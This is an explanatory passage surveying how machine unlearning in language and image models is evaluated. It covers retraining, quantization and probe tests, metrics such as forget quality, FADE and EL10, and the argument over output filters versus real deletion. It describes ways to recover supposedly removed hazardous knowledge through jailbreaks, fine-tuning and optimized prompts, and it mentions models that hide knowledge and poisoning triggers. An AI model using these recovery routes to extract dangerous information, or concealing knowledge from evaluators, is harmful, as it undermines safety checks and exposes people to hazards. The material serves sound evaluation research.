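To check whether the test can find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew was hiding them. They fine-tuned only the first half of its layers on the birthdays until it answered 98 per cent correctly. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half. Because the frozen layers couldn't change, they must still have contained the birthdays. The retain set was another group of invented birthdays, so the model had to keep giving those dates while hiding the others, rather than avoid all questions about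 birthdays.

Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the birthdays the model was meant to forget and stayed at 82 per cent on the others. Retraining the model on four parts brought accuracy on the hidden birthdays back to 83 per cent. Recovering the facts did not take the many attempts that hiding them had.

Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how far this carries over to models that hide facts without researchers arranging it. They also describe a case that their test would probably miss. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, such as a different layer, learning to reveal 628 of them might not help reveal the rest.

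The test can also fail if the evaluator tries too few training settings. Deeb and Roger examined a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. They recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model, but only after trying a wider range of settings than usual. An evaluator who had stopped earlier could have mistaken resistance to retraining for deletion.

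Their formal definition of a successful method reflects this problem. It judges a method by the highest accuracy that any attack can recover:

information left = max over attacks of (accuracy on the held-out facts after the attack)

The information an attack recovers is a lower bound on what is left in the weights. High accuracy shows that information remained, but low accuracy doesn't prove it was deleted, because nobody can try every attack and a different one might recover it.

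The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it can't show whether a skill such as programming has been removed. Retraining a model on some programming exercises would make it better at the others even if the skill had been removed, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether the skill was there before retraining.

### Why invented facts may be easier to delete

On the fine-tuned birthdays, gradient difference and training on wrong answers came close to real deletion. If the original model got nearly every birthday right, a recovery rate of 35 per cent would mean an accuracy of about 35 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for the model that had never seen the birthdays.

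Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse. A fact from pretraining may also appear in many documents and wordings, while the invented birthdays appear only in a small set of similar sentences. The choice of retain set doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the birthday and MMLU experiments both used MMLU subjects as the retain set but had opposite results.

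This matters for TOFU, PISTOL and every other benchmark that teaches a model invented facts before trying to remove them. A method could delete what a model learned about TOFU's fictional authors but only hide what it learned about Stephen King in pretraining. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing on pretrained facts when the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge. *Editing as Unlearning* also suggests that the two kinds of fact respond differently, since different methods did best on real-world facts and on invented contracts.

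TOFU adds its facts through fine-tuning, so it is practical to retrain a reference model for comparison. Testing on facts from pretraining is more realistic, but there is usually no such model to compare with.

The evidence comes from a single set of birthdays and is sensitive to small changes in that set. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them with unique names, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They don't explain why a few duplicates made such a difference. RMU's recovery rate stayed high on the corrected set, so a fact learned through fine-tuning isn't necessarily easy to delete with every method.

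### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. With four bits per weight, for example, each stored weight can take only 16 values. An advantage of simple rounding as a recovery test is that it uses no training data, so it can't teach the model anything.

Rounding may undo unlearning if the unlearning method changed the weights only slightly. Let s be the gap between neighbouring permitted values and d the distance that unlearning moved a weight, with d smaller than s. If weights are spread evenly between the permitted values,

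P(original and unlearned weights round to different values) = d/s

If d is a fiftieth of s, 98 per cent of the weights end up with the same values as if the developer had quantized the original model. The remaining 2 per cent may still be enough to preserve the unlearning. But the calculation shows why methods that change the weights as little as possible, to protect the model's other abilities, are the most likely to fail this test.

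Shen and colleagues tried to undo LUNAR's redirection by quantizing the model and by skipping the altered layers. Quantization recovered more of the words in the stored answers. This is weak evidence that the facts returned, because even a retrained model's wrong guesses share some words with those answers. The overlap stayed low, but that is also weak evidence of deletion, because LUNAR concentrates its changes in a few matrices, where they may be too large for quantization's rounding to erase.

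Quantization can also damage a model's general ability, so an evaluator would need to quantize the original model in the same way to check that a low score after quantization isn't just caused by this damage.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that an evaluator trains to read information from a model's activations, without changing the model's weights. If a probe can identify the supposedly forgotten subject from the activations but the model's answer doesn't identify it, the model may still process the subject internally and discard the result later.

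Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, applied probes to image classifiers that had unlearned a category of image. Such a network has two parts. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, z, called its features. A final layer, called the head, then computes a score for every class:

scores = Wz + b

where W and b are the head's weights. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. A linear probe keeps the encoder and trains a new head on labelled images, including images of the forgotten class.

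Boundary Shrink, one of the unlearning methods in the study, relabels each image in the forgotten class as the nearest wrong class, which can differ between images, and trains the network on the new labels. The method is designed to substitute a neighbouring class for the correct one. It doesn't require the encoder to stop distinguishing the forgotten class from the others.

TinyImageNet has 200 classes, with 50 test images each. For one class, the original network recognized 88 per cent of the test images. After Boundary Shrink it recognized 2 per cent (one image), but a linear probe on its features recognized 78 per cent. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that Boundary Shrink had changed only the network's outputs.

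But a linear probe is a new head trained on labelled images of the forgotten class, and general features for shapes and textures may be enough for it to recognize that class. In seven of the other nine TinyImageNet classes in the study, the probe did better on a network retrained without the class than on the Boundary Shrink network. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, the probe did better on the Boundary Shrink network in all ten.

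The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class, averaged over those nine TinyImageNet classes and all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The last row shows the result of a different test, relearning without images.

| Accuracy on the forgotten class (%) | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, Boundary Shrink | TinyImageNet, retrained | TinyImageNet, Boundary Shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own answer | 0.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
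| Linear probe | 79.9 | 89.4 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| Relearning without images | 32.7 | 70.5 | 38.2 | 25.1 |

Boundary Shrink's features seem to retain information specific to the forgotten class on CIFAR-10 but not, on average, on TinyImageNet. The 78 per cent result on TinyImageNet may reflect only how easy that class is to recognize. A probe result is hard to interpret without running the same probe on a retrained model.

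### Relearning without images

Dehghani and colleagues designed the test in the last row to avoid training the network on real examples. Their audit generates random points in feature space and classifies them with the network's head. It keeps the head's label for high-confidence points and assigns the forgotten class to low-confidence points, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. The audit then adjusts the head on all these points and leaves the encoder unchanged. It uses real images only to choose and test the final version.

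A head that called every image the forgotten class would recognize that class perfectly, so the score has to take account of damage to the other classes. Let R_f be the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, or zero if there is none. Let R_r be 1 minus any fall in accuracy on the retained classes. The relearning score is their harmonic mean:

RS = 2 × R_r × R_f / (R_r + R_f)

After unlearning with a method called Bad Teacher, for example, one network classified none of the images in the forgotten CIFAR-10 class correctly. The audit raised its accuracy on that class to 99.8 per cent, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 94.6 to 90.0 per cent. R_f is 0.998 and R_r is 0.954, which gives a relearning score of 0.98. The network retrained without that class scores 0.49, so the excess is also 0.49.

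A retrained network scores above zero even though it never saw the class and the audit showed it no images of the class. Features learned from other classes must have been enough to partly separate the new one. A test can therefore show recovery in a model that never stored the forgotten subject, even if the test teaches the model nothing about it. For this reason, Dehghani and colleagues treat the amount by which an unlearned model outscores the retrained network as stronger evidence of hidden information than the unlearned model's score alone. For Boundary Shrink, the largest excess in any class was 0.58 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.02 on TinyImageNet.

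The study also includes cases where a test missed information. In one CIFAR-100 network unlearned with Bad Teacher, a linear probe recognized 61 per cent of the forgotten class. The audit, which also put a linear head on the same features, reached 98 per cent, though it lowered accuracy on the other classes by about eight points. The probe's 61 per cent was therefore below what a linear head could recover from those features.

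The audit also missed information after a method called DELETE had unlearned five CIFAR-100 classes at once. The network's accuracy on those classes stayed at zero under the audit, but a different test, which restores a class using five real images of it, raised the accuracy to 39 per cent. The same test raised a retrained network's accuracy to only 8 per cent. An evaluator who relied on the audit would have wrongly concluded that the classes were gone.

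### What activations can't show about a language model

Probes can fail more badly on a language model. According to Deeb and Roger, probes on models unlearned with RMU don't reach high accuracy, although jailbreaks can still make those models reveal the information. RMU scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces, which are the same ones a probe reads. Later layers may still hold the facts and use them if a different prompt or a little retraining produces activations those layers can process.

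Like a model's answers, a probe's guesses can contain less information about a fact than the weights do, but not more. Take a fact with answer Y, and suppose that the evaluator trained the probe only on other, independent facts. For a fixed set of prompts, the probe's guess depends on the activations, which in turn depend on the weights, so

I(guess, Y) ≤ I(activations, Y) ≤ I(weights, Y)

A successful probe shows that the weights contain information about the fact. But a probe can fail even if the information is still there, because the probe is too simple to detect it or because the prompts didn't bring the fact into the activations.

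### A surface measure and an internal one

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan et al., 2026) combines a test of what a language model writes with a test meant to detect what information remains inside it. The paper's method, ERUF, finds the direction in which a person's name shifts the model's activations, suppresses that direction, and then trains an adapter to reproduce the suppression.

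The surface measure is the percentage of replies that contain the person's name. The internal measure, EL10, uses up to ten words associated with the person. It adds up the probability that the model gives those words over the first ten steps of its reply and divides the total by the same quantity for the original model:

EL10 = (probability of associated words after unlearning) / (probability of associated words before unlearning)

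An EL10 value of 1 means no change. Mahmood and colleagues classify a model as unstable if more than 5 per cent of its replies contain the name. Otherwise, they call the result attenuation when EL10 is below 1 and obfuscation when it is above 1.

| Model and method | Replies with the name (%) | EL10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ERUF | 1.10 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3B, ERUF | 0.00 | 3.06 |
| Qwen 14B, ERUF | 0.52 | 0.035 |
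| Qwen 8B, ERUF | 3.33 | 11.03 |
| Llama 8B, ReGLU | 1.52 | 13.13 |
| Llama 8B, LUNAR | 56.06 | 7.57 |
| Llama 8B, SimNPO | 72.73 | 0.82 |

The two Qwen models have similar name counts, but their EL10 values differ by a factor of about 300. The smaller model rarely gives the person's name, but it has become much more likely to start a reply with words connected to the person, which a count of names would miss. Counting names can also mark a harmless reply as a leak, such as a refusal that repeats the person's name.

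Despite its purpose, EL10 scores answers, so a router in front of an unchanged model could get a low value. ERUF also has an advantage on this measure, because its training directly lowers the probability of the words in the person's name, and EL10 uses parts of the name when it has too few other associated words.

Mahmood and colleagues therefore also tried indirect prompts, such as descriptions and aliases, on Llama 3.1 8B. These recovered information about the person from the original model in 63.9 per cent of cases. ERUF lowered that rate to 20.2 per cent, while LUNAR and SimNPO raised it to 70.2 and 74.6 per cent. After ERUF the information was harder to extract but still recoverable, and the prompts that worked best included ones in other languages and ones spread over several turns.

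Mahmood and colleagues present all this as evidence of weaker internal traces, "not as a formal guarantee of irreversible deletion". A more concrete reason for caution is that anyone who receives the adapter as a separate file can switch it off. The same is true of the adapter that Chen and colleagues train.

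## Comparing with a retrained model, and testing the metrics themselves

Recovery tests look for information that survived unlearning. Another remedy is to compare the unlearned model with a retrained reference model, using only their outputs and probabilities. The unlearned model can then fail by forgetting too much as well as too little. TOFU's forget quality, MUSE's privacy-leakage score and the newer FADE measure all work this way.

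### Forget quality

Forget quality is TOFU's main forgetting score, and the statistical test that Liu and colleagues passed with an unchanged model. The evaluator computes it in five steps:

1. Calculate the unlearned model's truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of wrong and right answers, for every forget question.
2. Do the same for the retrained model.
3. For each model, plot the share of questions whose truth ratio is at or below x, for every value of x. Call the two curves F_U(x) and F_R(x).
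4. Find the widest vertical gap between the curves, D = max |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|.
5. Convert D into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

The last three steps make up the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Its p-value is the score, so a high value counts as good forgetting. The direction of the gap doesn't matter, so a model can also fail because its truth ratios are too high.

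Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 per cent of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.5, but only 30 per cent of the retrained model's are. If the curves are never further apart than this, D is 0.2. With n questions, the p-value is approximately

p = 2 × e^(−n × D²)

For TOFU's smallest forget set, which has 40 questions, p is about 0.40, so the gap could easily be due to chance. For the largest, which has 400, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002. A small forget set may therefore give a high p-value even when the difference is quite large.

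TOFU uses truth ratios because random variation in training can lead two models that never saw the forget set to give the same answer different probabilities. Comparing the truth ratios of such models on the forget questions gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. TOFU also warns that a model that writes gibberish may give right and wrong answers equally low probabilities, and its truth ratios may then match the retrained model's. TOFU relies on a separate score for general usefulness to detect such a model.

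Researchers often report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the best score is 0. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* describes a model whose score rose from −20.73 to −5.03 after gradient ascent on 1 per cent of TOFU's authors. The model still gave the stored answer that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. A score of −5.03 is a clear failure, since it means a p-value of about 0.00001. But someone who looked only at the improvement would think the model had forgotten a great deal.

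### MUSE's privacy-leakage score

MUSE's comparison uses a membership inference attack, which gives each text a familiarity score based on the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The evaluator runs it on texts from the forget set and on similar texts, called the holdout set, that the model never trained on.

The result is the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen forget text a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen holdout text. An AUC of 1 means the attack always tells the two apart, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

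A model that never saw the forget set should get an AUC of 0.5, but only if the two sets of texts are otherwise alike. If the forget texts use plainer language, any model may assign them higher probability. MUSE therefore uses the retrained model's AUC as the target.

Suppose the retrained model gets 0.55 and the original model 0.95. An unlearned model at 0.57 shows almost no trace of the forget set. One at 0.10 has overshot, because unlearning made the forget texts so improbable that they stand out from the holdout texts. An attacker could reverse every guess and be right 90 per cent of the time. At either 0.95 or 0.10, an attacker could tell that a patient's records were in the training data.

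Including a comparison with a retrained model can sharply change how unlearning methods rank. Dorna and colleagues combined scores for forgetting, usefulness and privacy. The privacy score measured how closely the results of four membership attacks on the unlearned model matched their results on a retrained model. Gradient difference came last of eight methods, with an overall score of 0.009. When they left out the privacy score, it came first with 0.87, ahead of the retrained model.

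### FADE

Forget quality and privacy leakage both use texts that somebody chose in advance. The metric proposed in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses texts that the two models write themselves. Its full name is Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence, or FADE. The evaluator has each model write 100 replies to every forget question and then calculates how probable each reply is under both models. With P_R for the retrained model's probabilities, P_U for the unlearned model's, x for a reply and q for a question,

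FADE = E_R[ log( P_R(x | q) / P_U(x | q) ) ] + E_U[ log( P_U(x | q) / P_R(x | q) ) ]

E_R is the average over replies that the retrained model wrote, and E_U is the average over replies that the unlearned model wrote. The first term is large if the unlearned model would rarely give the retrained model's replies, and the second is large if the retrained model would rarely give the unlearned model's replies. If each reply is equally likely under both models, both terms are zero.

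The invented novelist X, who was born in Lisbon, shows what this penalizes. Suppose that there are only eleven possible replies, ten cities and "I don't know". The retrained model gives each city 9.9 per cent and "I don't know" 1 per cent. The original model gives Lisbon 99 per cent and each other reply 0.1 per cent, and another model does the same with Oslo. A refusing model gives "I don't know" 99 per cent and each city 0.1 per cent. With natural logarithms, the results are:

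| System | FADE |
|---|---|
| Original model, says "Lisbon" | 6.1 |
| Model that says "Oslo" | 6.1 |
| Model that refuses | 9.0 |
| Router to the retrained model | 0 |

FADE detects both the blanket refusal and the overconfident wrong answer, which would do well on a score that only counted missing answers. But it gives the original model and the one that says "Oslo" the same value, because it measures distance from the retrained model regardless of which answer is right. A high value therefore doesn't show that information survived.

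### What FADE found

The researchers tested five unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU. As a baseline, they measured how much retrained models differ from one another when only the random seed changes. None of the methods came close to that baseline. DPO and negative preference optimization often levelled off far above it, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further from it as training went on.

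The fifth method, inverted hinge loss, had nearly the best possible forget quality on the task of forgetting a tenth of the authors, and it kept the model useful on other questions. But the model output "the the the the" when asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father.

The retrained models answered that question with plausible guesses. Three of them assigned probabilities of about 15, 41 and 18 per cent to the reply "a respected dermatologist in Taipei", while the model trained with DPO assigned it about one in a billion. These figures are converted from the paper's log scale. The retrained model would almost never have written the DPO model's reply, "My understanding doesn't cover that subject."

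That refusal looks so unnatural partly because TOFU's retrained models guess instead. They have just been trained to answer thousands of questions about invented authors. A retrained chat model that normally declines questions about unknown people might decline this one too, and the metric would then penalise a refusal much less.

The paper also applies FADE to image generators that had unlearned the style of a painter. Exact probabilities require too much computation for these models, so the paper estimates them from how well each model removes noise from an image. The usual metric is the share of generated images that a classifier no longer assigns to the painter. Two methods, EDiff and ESD, score 98 per cent or more on this metric for all three painters.

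| FADE | Monet | Picasso | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| A second retrained model | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| EDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |
| ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |

Both methods moved the model further from the reference than it had been before unlearning. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the retrained models produce a consistent wrong style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds, while the models unlearned with EDiff and ESD produce images with hardly any style. Anyone who noticed that only certain painters' names had this effect could work out what the developer had tried to remove. *TILDE* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method for image generators, has since adopted FADE alongside the classifier scores.

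### What the comparison can't do

A router to the retrained model passes FADE as easily as it passes TOFU's and MUSE's scores.

A larger practical problem is that the retrained model rarely exists outside benchmarks such as TOFU. A developer who had retrained a large commercial model could release it instead of using unlearning. The comparison is useful for testing methods on small models, but it can't check a company's deployed model. Applying the small-model results to that model requires assuming that a method works the same way on both, which Deeb and Roger's results give reason to doubt.

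Some unlearning requests don't define a retrained model to compare against. Yoon and colleagues give the example of making a model forget how to help with bomb-making. The developer must decide whether that request covers the relevant chemistry before anyone can determine which documents to leave out of the retraining.

For these reasons, researchers who work on evaluation often look for a metric that doesn't require a retrained model each time. They then have to find out whether that metric can be trusted.

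### Sixty models with known knowledge

Dorna and colleagues tested the faithfulness and robustness of 12 metrics on models whose training they controlled. They used a one-billion-parameter Llama model and the 400 TOFU questions about a tenth of the benchmark's authors.

A faithful metric gives higher scores to models that have the knowledge than to models that lack it. The test of faithfulness used 30 models of each kind. The models with the knowledge learned it from the original questions and answers, from paraphrases or from biographies. The models without it trained only on data about authors outside the forget set, or on that data plus either wrong answers to the forget questions or biographies of real celebrities. Each of these three variants per kind was trained with five learning rates and two training lengths. This variety makes it harder for a metric to succeed by recognizing a sentence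 template.

Faithfulness is an AUC, as in MUSE's score, but computed over pairs of models instead of pairs of texts. There are 900 ways to pair a model that has the knowledge with one that lacks it. ROUGE's faithfulness of 0.79 means that it ranks about 190 of those pairs in the wrong order, while the truth ratio, at 0.95, misranks about 45.

Robustness concerns models that a metric has already passed as unlearned. Dorna and colleagues drew on roughly 400 models from eight unlearning methods, leaving out those that had lost more than a fifth of their usefulness. They trained each model on the forget set for one pass and compared its gain with a retrained model's gain from the same training:

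relearning robustness = min( 1, retrained model's gain / unlearned model's gain )

If the retrained model's score rises by 0.3 and the unlearned model's by 0.6, the result is 0.5. The unlearned model's faster gain suggests that it was recovering knowledge the metric had missed. The researchers also rounded the weights to four bits and counted any resulting rise in a metric's value against that metric.

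The table shows the results. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either faithfulness or robustness is low.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to rounding | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
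| ROUGE on paraphrases | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the stored answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE with a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, four versions | 0.81–0.93 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.40–0.59 | 0.61–0.71 |

Extraction strength ranked first. It measures how much of an answer the evaluator must supply before the model completes it. Exact memorization ranked second. It measures how often the model predicts the next token correctly when given the correct answer up to that point. The ranking below those two means little, because seven metrics have overall scores between 0.69 and 0.73 despite having different strengths. The truth ratio is the most faithful metric but does badly after relearning, while the probability of a paraphrase is the least faithful but does best after relearning.

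Three of the four membership attacks are highly faithful, but rounding easily changes their results. Dorna and colleagues therefore caution against relying on such attacks alone, and cite earlier work in which rounding reversed a favourable privacy score on MUSE. They didn't test forget quality in this way.

The faithfulness test has a more basic limitation. All 30 models with the knowledge had learned it through ordinary training, and none had been trained to hide it. The test therefore measures whether a metric can distinguish accessible knowledge from missing knowledge, which is easier than distinguishing hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. The robustness test does include models that may still contain hidden knowledge, such as those trained to refuse, but nobody knows how much knowledge was deleted from each one. Dorna and colleagues accept that better metrics will need "newer adversarial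 model setups" to challenge them.

### Separating knowledge from surface behaviour

A year earlier, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, had set out why a good metric should withstand attacks. They drew a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another:

- knowledge → metric
- knowledge → behaviour
- attack → surface behaviour → behaviour

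A jailbreak prompt changes what the model writes without changing what it has learned, so a metric that depends on knowledge should give largely the same results with or without it. If the results change a lot, the metric was probably measuring surface behaviour.

Wang and colleagues tested this with five metrics and four attacks: jailbreak prompts, reading answers from the middle layers, retraining on the forget set, and randomly replacing 5 per cent of the words in the target text. They used two models, three sizes of forget set and four unlearning methods. They expected a metric to rank the unlearned models in much the same way before and after an attack, even if its values changed. They measured this by the correlation between the scores before and after, which is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line. Extraction strength was the most robust metric overall, as Dorna and colleagues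 also found later, and ROUGE was among the least robust.

Retraining on the forget set doesn't fit the diagram, because it adds knowledge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and give more weight to the jailbreaks and the middle-layer readings. They also say they can't fully separate a bad metric from a bad unlearning method, so they pool results across methods to reduce the problem.

A high correlation can also be misleading. If several systems used filters of varying quality, and each filter blocked jailbreak prompts as reliably as ordinary questions, every system's score would be the same before and after the attack. The metric would look perfectly robust, even though the systems all had the same knowledge and their scores differed only because of surface behaviour.

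The diagram leaves out unlearning itself. Refusal tuning may act through surface behaviour, as a jailbreak does, but in the opposite direction. A metric that depended only on knowledge would give a model the same score before and after it learned to refuse, if nothing else changed.

Extraction strength has some of this property. Wang and colleagues compared methods after blending each unlearned model's weights with the original's, using as much of the unlearned model as they could while keeping about 90 per cent of the original extraction strength on other data. When Llama-2-7B had to forget a tenth of the authors, extraction strength fell from 0.83 to 0.74 after training the model to say "I don't know", and to 0.10 after gradient difference. Because the evaluator supplies the start of the answer, a model that has learned only to open with a refusal may continue with the fact. Some of the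 0.74 may also come from the original weights in the blend. When the model had to forget 1 per cent of the authors, refusal training reduced extraction strength from 0.80 to 0.24, so the metric doesn't always detect knowledge hidden by a refusal.

### A control that has deleted nothing

These studies suggest a simple control for any new metric. Researchers can put a guardrail around a model that knows the forget set, leave its weights unchanged, and score the whole system. If the score indicates successful forgetting, the metric can't distinguish deletion from that kind of substitution.

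Neither study did this. Wang and colleagues compared models unlearned by training, and Dorna and colleagues included no filter or router among their models. Dorna and colleagues mention prompt-based methods but exclude them, partly because they become impractical as removal requests accumulate. Being impractical to deploy doesn't make such a method less useful as a control.

Other researchers have run such controls, sometimes without presenting them as tests of a metric. Forget quality fails the control with Liu and colleagues' filtered models, and Dahal and colleagues' connectivity score fails it with their prompt-only baseline. Chen and colleagues' forced-choice test did better, because it found knowledge in a model whose only change was an instruction to decline. Deeb and Roger's retraining test also recovered facts that they had trained a model to hide.

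The control also supplies the probability of a low score when the information is still stored, which the Bayes calculation requires. If the control system passes a metric every time, that probability is 1, and a low score on that metric is not evidence for deletion over that form of substitution.

An evaluator should test a metric against several guardrails, because it may detect some and miss others. FADE would flag a filter that always refuses but pass a router that sends questions to the retrained model. Extraction strength may flag a model that has learned to open with a refusal but pass a filter that blocks the question along with any part of the answer. The evaluator should also run a retrained model through the same metric, because a metric that fails every system would otherwise seem to detect substitution very well.

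## When substitution is enough, and what it costs

It isn't necessarily a problem if a system still stores the information. Many people use language models only through an API, which lets them send text to a company's servers and get text back without receiving the weights. If the system reliably leaves X's birthplace out of its replies, it may make no difference to these people that the weights still contain it.

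### The case for judging outputs alone

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* defends filters by considering who could get at the data. If a company published its model before someone asked for removal, copies containing that person's data are already in circulation, and changing the company's own copy won't affect them. The paper concludes that unlearning for privacy makes sense only when people can reach the model solely through an API. In that setting, privacy depends on the model's outputs, and a filter can protect the data as well as fine-tuning can.

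They add that nobody has conclusively shown fine-tuning to be the better protection. Attackers have recovered supposedly forgotten information from fine-tuned models too. Some studies found filters harder to jailbreak, while others found inputs that defeat them. An API user can't query a system and a retrained model side by side. They think comparing the two may suit a strict audit but could make evaluators overlook methods that work against realistic users.

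The argument doesn't cover a developer who removes data before first releasing the weights. In that case the public has no earlier copy and can extract only what the released weights contain. The argument also assumes honest but curious users, which is reasonable when the information being removed is somebody's birthplace, but much less so when it concerns weapons.

Deeb and Roger concede that safety may require only that dangerous information be hard enough to get, and that a model could in principle resist jailbreaks while still storing it. But they worry that researchers can't measure this resistance well. For example, models unlearned with RMU withstood many automated attacks, but people writing jailbreaks by hand still got hazardous information out of them. If the information were gone, no prompt could retrieve it, so nobody would need to test prompts one at a time.

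But their retraining test can't prove removal either, and it restored at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining. A developer is therefore choosing between protection that is hard to measure and protection that the methods they tested don't provide.

### Sorting methods by their aim

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), divides unlearning methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge. They include gradient ascent and its variants, such as negative preference optimization, and task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Suppression-intended methods are meant to control the output, even if the knowledge remains. They include refusal tuning, training on wrong answers, prompts, corrupted embeddings,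 RMU and LUNAR.

A method designed to remove knowledge can end up suppressing it instead, as Ren and colleagues' discussion of gradient ascent shows. They describe an experiment that used TOFU questions about three groups of invented authors: some to forget, some to keep and some that the model had never seen. After unlearning, the model's internal representations of the kept and never-seen authors were still close together, while those of the forgotten authors formed a distant cluster. A model that had lost its knowledge of the forgotten authors should process them much like the ones it never saw. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model treats the forget data as a signal to act ignorant.

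They doubt that anyone can yet do better. No theory guarantees that an unlearning method removes the influence of particular data from a language model, and no experiment can conclusively verify the removal. Training spreads that influence across a huge number of weights, and reversing the training loss may not undo it.

They also don't think removal is always necessary. They argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial products if the model doesn't reproduce the target under expected conditions of use, and that a developer may even prefer it. But they still want removal to remain a central research goal, and suggest that data protection law might require it, whereas filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression.

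Li and colleagues took the opposite view of hazardous knowledge when they proposed WMDP, because they were thinking of people who jailbreak or fine-tune a model. Most definitions of expected use exclude these people, but they are the reason for removing the knowledge.

### Whether to restrict the word

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model. They sort other methods into five kinds: those that lower the likelihood of certain outputs, scramble internal representations, edit knowledge, teach refusal, or intervene while the model runs, as filters do. They don't dismiss any of these, but they want developers to state a method's aim and evaluate the method against it. For instance, a developer selling a filter might report how often protected information gets through, without claiming to have matched a retrained model.

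The best objection is that a retrained model may not be what anybody wants. People who ask for removal usually care about who can see the information. A retrained model may still reveal it if another document in the training data contains it, and if the model hasn't learned the answer, it may give a false one. A system that always refuses to answer handles both cases better.

Yoon and colleagues accept most of this. They write that withholding answers is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs, and that retraining doesn't guarantee that a model will stay silent or answer accurately. But they think that if someone wants a system to stay silent about facts it could properly learn elsewhere, developers should call that an output policy. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term for data unlearning and behaviour unlearning, provided that each label had its own standard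 of evidence.

A developer can't tell from their reply which of the two to provide, but it does show that controlling a model's answers can't satisfy some requests. In a poisoning attack, someone plants training examples that make a model misbehave, perhaps whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer wants to remove the misbehaviour, and blocking questions about the planted examples wouldn't do that. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects. The same problem arises when a model gains mathematical skill from unauthorized solutions. In both cases, the harm reaches API users even if nobody can extract the training examples.

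### A hosted service, released weights and an erasure request

Substitution is easiest to defend for a hosted service if the harm lies in disclosing information, because the provider sees every question and reply and can repair a filter after a leak. How strong the filter must be depends on the users. Changing the weights isn't a dependable alternative against determined users. Ren and colleagues cite an attack that added optimized text to questions and recovered 54 per cent of the knowledge a model had supposedly forgotten.

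If a provider lets customers fine-tune the model through the API, a customer without access to the weights could still retrain it on some of the forgotten facts and see whether others return, as Deeb and Roger did. A filter would help only if the provider also applied it to the customer's version.

A filter offers no protection once the weights are released. Ren and colleagues add that an adapter can't erase what the frozen base model learned, whatever loss the developer trains it with. Refusal tuning and redirection are built into the released weights, but the weights still contain any knowledge these methods hide. A developer could retrain from scratch without the dangerous material, which Deeb and Roger consider impractical at the scale of pretraining, or could choose not to release the model.

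If the old weights are already public, a new version can still do some good. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* notes that companies building products on a model may switch to a safer version to protect their users and limit their liability. This helps when the problem is harmful output, but not when someone's records are in the old copies.

It is still unclear whether blocking outputs satisfies a *legal erasure request*. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand erasure when, for example, they withdraw consent or a company processed their data unlawfully. According to Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era*, some regulators have proposed filtering outputs as an alternative to deletion, and AI companies seem to have adopted it. The post calls this imperfect because the data stays in the system. It also questions unlearning, because it is debatable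 whether an approximate method would count as the "complete and permanent erasure" that some privacy laws envisage.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together national regulators, addressed a related question in Opinion 28/2024, after the Irish regulator asked when and how an AI model can count as anonymous. The answer matters because the regulation doesn't apply to anonymous information. But deciding that a particular model is not anonymous would not settle whether a filter around it satisfies an erasure request.

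*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and output suppression as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can contribute to legal compliance. A company that installs an output filter and tells someone it has erased her data makes this mistake, even if the filter never fails.

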